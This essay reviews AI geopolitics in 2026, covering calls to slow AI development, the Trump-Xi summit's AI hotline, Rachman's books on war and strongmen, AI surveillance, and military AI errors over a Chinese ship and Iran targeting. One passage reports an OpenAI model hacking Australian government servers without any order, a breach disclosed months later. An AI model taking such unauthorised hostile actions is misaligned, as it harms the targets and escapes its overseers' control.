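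The table also treats the two countries as equals, but China has been behind. An agreement to stop where they are would leave it in second place. If Beijing values that outcome at 2.5 rather than 4, accelerating is its better choice whatever Washington does, even though Washington's own payoffs are still those of a stag hunt. In *MAD problem*, Tong Zhao, an arms control specialist at the Carnegie Endowment, says that Chinese strategists are generally sceptical of agreements with a technologically superior country. The "unequal treaties" that foreign powers imposed on China in the 19th century have made officials wary of any deal that might keep it in second place, and some fear that a request for safety data is a trick to obtain Chinese secrets. This supports Mallaby's view that a stronger China may be easier to deal with. Moscow also agreed to limit its missiles only once it had roughly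 caught up.

### The calls to slow down and the September summit

In September 2026 Dario Amodei of Anthropic called for a slowdown in AI development. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Hassabis and Musk backed him, according to *AI leaders beg*, published by Axios that December. Wysocki (2026), in *What Pope Leo has said about an ‘A.I. pause’*, wrote that the pope had been talking about a pause long before the "pandemonium". But the four men ran competing companies, and companies face the same problem as countries. Each may prefer that all of them slow down but still refuse to do so alone. Unlike countries, companies have a government above them that could make them all slow down together.

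That government declined. In May, Trump had already rejected his own administration's plan for vetting new models. *Trump-Xi Summit Yields AI Dialogue, No Agreement* (Mills, 2026) reports that in September he said he would "leave it exactly where it is" on regulating advanced AI and named the Department of Justice as the main guardrail. In November, Amodei went further in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, proposing laws that would require outside tests and a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model helps to build the next. David Sacks, an adviser to Trump, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that the leading companies wanted rules that suited them.

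Neither answer rests on what China might do. If rivalry were what defeated restraint, the president would want to slow down but not dare. ChinaTechNews' *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026) noted that Trump has repeatedly dismissed the idea that AI could threaten humanity. Mutual restraint may therefore not be a top priority for him. Better inspections would not change his mind, though a serious accident might. The Democrats won both houses of Congress that November, which may give proposals like Amodei's a better hearing, but Trump could still veto them.

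Europe has not filled this regulatory gap. The EU has had an AI law since 2024, but an amendment in July 2026 postponed its requirements for high-risk systems until December 2027 and August 2028, The National Law Review reported. The country where national rules would matter most has not tried them, so they have not been shown to fail.

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed in November 2024 that human beings, not AI, should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. Xi's visit to Washington in the last week of September 2026 produced agreements on trade and military communications, and a further one on AI. For AI, the White House announced two modest measures: a channel for communicating about incidents, and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" to exchange views on risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November. Trump dislikes the term "artificial intelligence" and had proposed "super intelligence"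 instead. According to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026), the White House said that both leaders had agreed to use the new term. But the Chinese statement on the same dialogue, quoted in ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), still used the term "AI".

The announced terms do not limit what either country may build or provide for inspections. Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, said there were "no specific new AI developments". ChinaFile's *What Actually Happened at the Xi-Trump Summit* (2026) concluded that the meeting had left competition over technology unresolved. Xi's statement that AI must remain under human control did not commit him to any action. Analysts who spoke to CBS News were more optimistic and thought that the new working groups could stop disputes from escalating. In the comparison with nuclear arms control,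 the two governments are at the stage Washington and Moscow reached with their 1963 hotline, nine years before those two governments limited their missiles.

A hotline can still be useful. During the visit, news broke that an OpenAI model had hacked into Australian government servers in June. Cory Alpert wrote in The Straits Times' *US v China* (2026) that the incident raised the prospect of AI systems committing hostile acts that no politician had ordered. If an American model did the same to a Chinese ministry, Beijing would need to find out quickly whether it was under attack, and it could use the new channel to ask. But Information Age reported that the Australian government did not learn of the June breach until September. Washington can warn Beijing about an incident only if the company responsible has disclosed it, so even this small agreement will need a national law that makes companies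 report.

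## AI in war and in the hands of strongman leaders

The hotline that Washington and Beijing agreed on in September 2026 will help only if both governments ask what has happened before they react. Rachman's two most recent books give reasons to doubt that they would. One is about a world with several wars under way, and the other is about countries where one man makes the important decisions.

### From regional wars to a world war

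In *War is Interested in You*, Rachman (2026) argues that a long period of stable relations among the major powers is ending. The United States has lost much of the pre-eminence it had after the cold war, and Russia, China, Iran and North Korea want to overturn the international order. He considers how likely the fighting in Ukraine and the Middle East, together with the rivalry in East Asia, is to widen into a global war.

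The October 2026 podcast episode about the book was titled "Are we sleepwalking into a third world war?" "Sleepwalking" alludes to the historian Christopher Clark's description of the European leaders of 1914, who stumbled into the First World War without seeing what it would be. A *Financial Times* essay took up the theme, and the headline of a Greek summary, The Paper's *«Υπνοβατεί» ο πλανήτης προς έναν Γ” Παγκόσμιο Πόλεμο* (2026), mentions three dangerous fronts and the fear of a fatal mistake. If the danger is such a mistake, a world war could begin without any government wanting one.

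The wars are already connected in some ways. Iran supplied the Shahed attack drones that Russia launched at Ukrainian cities, and North Korean soldiers fought for Russia in its Kursk region. The American and Israeli war on Iran, which began in February 2026, has also spread. In October the Houthis, an Iranian-backed movement in Yemen, hit Riyadh's main airport with a missile. Rachman devoted an episode to that conflict, partly to discuss how Saudi Arabia's allies, including the United States, Turkey and Pakistan, would respond.

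Neither Russia nor China went to war for Iran, although both had close ties with it. In 1914 Austria's attack on Serbia drew in Russia, Germany, France and Britain within about a week, largely because of their alliances. No treaty binds Rachman's four countries in that way. They share an adversary, which may not be enough to make one of them fight for another.

A Russian state-owned outlet translated an article Rachman wrote for the German magazine *Der Spiegel* as *Мир стоит на пороге глобальной эскалации. Вспыхнуть может где угодно* (2026) ("The world is on the brink of global escalation. It could flare up anywhere"). According to the outlet's summary, Rachman now counts the United States with Russia and China among the powers that see the world as spheres of influence, and he sees a risk in their wish to agree on a new division of it. Such a bargain might keep the three from fighting one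 another, but it would not bind Ukraine or Taiwan, whose people might resist being part of another country's sphere.

Neither the publisher's description of the book nor the notes to the October episode mentions drones, autonomous weapons or AI. Both are too short to show what the 336-page book leaves out, but they give no grounds for attributing a view on military AI to Rachman.

### The strongmen

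Dividing the world by personal agreement would suit the rulers Rachman describes in *The Age of the Strongman* (2022). By his definition, a strongman leader builds a cult of personality, has contempt for the rule of law, claims to speak for the real people against an elite, and relies on fear and nationalism. His archetype is Vladimir Putin, who became Russia's acting president on the last day of 1999. The other leaders in the book include Xi Jinping, Donald Trump, Recep Tayyip Erdoğan in Turkey, Narendra Modi in India, Viktor Orbán in Hungary, and Jair Bolsonaro in Brazil.

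Rachman thinks these strongmen rose in the same period because liberalism was in trouble in many places at once. The 2008 crash discredited the people who had been running the economy, and migration unsettled many voters. China's success weakened the belief that a country had to become democratic to grow rich. Social media also helped by letting politicians reach millions of followers without going through newspapers or broadcasters. That explanation fits Trump and Bolsonaro well, but Putin and Erdoğan came to power before Facebook existed.

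An obvious objection is that the category groups leaders who have little in common. Boris Johnson has a chapter in the book, yet his own ministers forced him out within months of its publication. Bolsonaro lost an election that autumn and later went to prison. Xi has abolished the limit on his terms as president, and Chinese voters cannot remove him. Rachman anticipated this objection and placed the leaders on a spectrum, from absolute rulers such as Xi to elected politicians who try to weaken democratic rules. Putin and Erdoğan fall in between because they hold elections but jail their opponents. The spectrum is a fair answer if the subject is political style. But what a leader can do depends more on whether courts, voters and colleagues can stop him, and in that respect Johnson and Xi are hardly comparable.

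Xi, Trump and Putin practised an extreme form of personal diplomacy at their meeting in Shenzhen in November 2026. Xi called the meeting "groundbreaking" and sat at the head of the table. For his episode about it, Rachman interviewed Evan Medeiros, who ran China policy in Barack Obama's White House. They discussed Beijing's efforts to present Xi as the central figure, and the quarrels over technology, trade and Taiwan that the meeting left unresolved. In *Danger Ahead*, a review of Rachman's new book and one other, Attia (2026) thought that the meeting had raised the prospect of a closer understanding among the strongmen.

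The episode notes call the symbolism of the meeting extraordinary, but Rachman's earlier writing suggests some scepticism. In 2023 he remarked on Trump's habit of abusing China while praising Xi, which is a reason to treat warm words between the two men as poor evidence about relations between their countries. Strongmen can make and abandon agreements quickly because few people at home can block them.

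### Whether AI helps autocrats

After the cold war, many people in the West expected computers and the internet to weaken dictators, as James Lindsay recalls in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Rising Threat of Great Power War and the Lessons of 1914* (2026). But China's rulers learned to censor the internet, and AI has since made it much cheaper for them to watch people. The East German secret police had about 90,000 full-time staff for a population of some 16 million. With face recognition, a few officers can search the footage from every camera in a city.

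Research on China suggests that face recognition helps authorities suppress unrest. In *AI-tocracy* (2023), the economist Martin Beraja and colleagues compared records of local unrest with government purchases of face-recognition systems. Local authorities bought more of the technology after protests, and the purchases reduced later unrest. The contracts also helped the winning companies develop new products.

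Henry Farrell, Abraham Newman and Jeremy Wallace argued in *Foreign Affairs* in 2022 that AI can mislead authoritarian rulers about their own people. Frightened citizens hide their opinions and officials hide bad news, so a system trained on what they write will repeat the flattering version. That November, crowds in several Chinese cities protested against covid lockdowns, and some called for Xi to resign. Surveillance had not prevented the protests, though the police later used phone data to trace people who had taken part. The government dropped the lockdowns within weeks. The technology seems to have helped the police find protesters more than it helped Xi learn how angry people were.

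Insiders are also a greater threat to most dictators than the public is. The political scientist Milan Svolik counted 303 authoritarian leaders who lost power by unconstitutional means between 1946 and 2008. Insiders removed more than two thirds of them, and popular uprisings removed about a tenth. A ruler can use surveillance on his own generals, but whoever runs the system becomes another insider he has to fear.

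Autonomous weapons could help a strongman leader more, because with enough armed drones he would need the loyalty of far fewer people. Dictators have always needed soldiers who will fire on a crowd, and the Moscow coup of August 1991 collapsed partly because troops would not storm the Russian parliament.

Elected strongmen, by contrast, govern countries with courts and newspapers that can expose how the police use the technology. Steve Feldstein of the Carnegie Endowment found in 2019 that at least 75 of 176 countries were using AI for surveillance, including about half of the advanced democracies. Buying the technology evidently does not turn a democracy into a dictatorship, but it gives a powerful tool to any later leader who escapes the courts' control.

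Rulers also depend on the companies that make AI. In November 2020, Beijing stopped the stock market listing of Ant Group days after its founder, Jack Ma, had criticised regulators. Trump has been more accommodating to technology bosses. The reading list for Rachman's October 2026 episode with Toby Ord includes an article, listed without a byline, headed "Donald Trump praises tech bosses' 'self-regulation' of AI".

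### False intelligence and a Chinese ship

In *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*, Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed for CNN that AI had helped to produce a false American intelligence report in spring 2026, during the war with Iran. The report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying components for a nuclear weapons programme. Schuler (2026) describes the events in *AI Error Nearly Triggered U.S. Intercept of Chinese Ship, CNN Reports*. An analyst at Special Operations Command queried a chatbot using intelligence about the ship's manifest. The chatbot combined public information with classified intercepts and misidentified the cargo. The analyst then used AI again to turn the answer into a standard intelligence report, which circulated through the military looking like any other. Aircraft were in the air and armed personnel were preparing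 to board when officials looked at the underlying intelligence and stopped the operation.

CNN relied on four anonymous sources and could not establish what the ship was carrying. One source said the episode "almost started a war", which is a guess about how Beijing would have reacted. An earlier case suggests China might not have gone to war. In 1993 the United States accused the *Yinhe*, a Chinese freighter bound for Iran, of carrying ingredients for chemical weapons. Inspectors searched it in a Saudi port and found none. China was furious, but there was no fighting.

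Human analysts can make this kind of mistake without AI. But the *Yinhe* dispute lasted for weeks, which gave the two governments time to arrange an inspection. In 2026, American aircraft took off before anyone had properly checked the source. The standard format also hid the weakness of the evidence, because readers could not tell that a chatbot had supplied the central claim.

The Pentagon is using AI more widely. In January 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, published a strategy for an "AI-first" force, in which AI would help with everything from planning campaigns to carrying out strikes. The department's principles require people to exercise judgement over such systems. But according to CNN, systems and safety procedures vary across the military, and there is no common standard for verifying what AI produces.

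### Air power over Iran

AI had a larger role in the bombing of Iran. Military Times, citing the *Washington Post*, reported that in the first 24 hours targeting software generated hundreds of strike coordinates and helped American forces hit more than 1,000 targets. That is about one target every 86 seconds. If an analyst needed half an hour to check each one, 1,000 targets would take 500 hours, or 21 analysts working for the full 24 hours. Planners can do much of the checking before a war begins, but their information may be out of date by the time of the strikes.

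Something like this seems to have happened at an Iranian school that American forces hit. Sources who knew the preliminary findings told CNN that Central Command had based the coordinates on old intelligence, which the Defense Intelligence Agency had not updated to show the school. The headline of The Decoder's *The US military used AI to pick thousands of targets* differs slightly, saying that the military missed a note identifying the building as a school. In both accounts the information was not properly checked, and nobody has shown that AI caused the failure. A similar error led an American aircraft to bomb the Chinese embassy in Belgrade in 1999, when the CIA used outdated maps to locate its target.

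Jack Shanahan, the retired general who first led Project Maven, the Pentagon's AI targeting programme, told the *Los Angeles Times* that a command has no excuse for failing to verify its intelligence. He added that targeting had declined as a career during two decades of counterterrorism, and by 2017 he could barely find people to fill the posts. So the software arrived while the number of people who could check its results was shrinking.

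Drones have clearly changed soldiers' daily experience of the war in Ukraine. In Engelsberg Ideas' *A debrief with Ukraine's soldiers* (2026), soldiers back from the front describe it as a vast space policed by drones. *The first algorithmic war* (2026), also from Engelsberg Ideas, argues that algorithms have brought the biggest change in the nature of conflict since 1945. Yet nearly five years after Russia invaded in February 2022, neither side has won. Both armies have drones, and when either can spot and attack a gathering of troops within minutes, the other struggles to mass enough of them to break through.

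The United States had a much greater technical advantage over Iran, but hitting many targets quickly did not bring a quick settlement. On 19 March Rachman discussed the war's "heavy cost" with the defence analyst Jack Watling in *The Rachman Review*, and seven months later Iran's Houthi allies were attacking Saudi airports. The weaker side can use AI too. Schuler reports that an Iran-linked user used Anthropic's Claude to help build a system for tracking American naval forces from public information, before the company stopped it.

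It is harder to say whether AI makes war more likely. A photo caption in The Irish Times' *Bytes and Bullets* (2026), a review of Feldstein's book on military technology, attributes both the escalation and the lethality of recent wars to machine-led decisions. The effect on lethality is easier to demonstrate. AI did not start a war in either of the two 2026 cases, and people decided to attack Iran. Still, a government may be more willing to attack if it expects software to find 1,000 targets on the first day, because the war will look short and cheap.

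In a war between the United States and China, both armies would have fast targeting software. Shanahan has predicted that AI would be central to such a war, and that within 20 years algorithms would be competing against algorithms. American officials had time to reread the intelligence about the Chinese ship because nobody was shooting at them. Commanders who expected enemy software to find their forces within minutes would be under much more pressure to fire before checking their intelligence.
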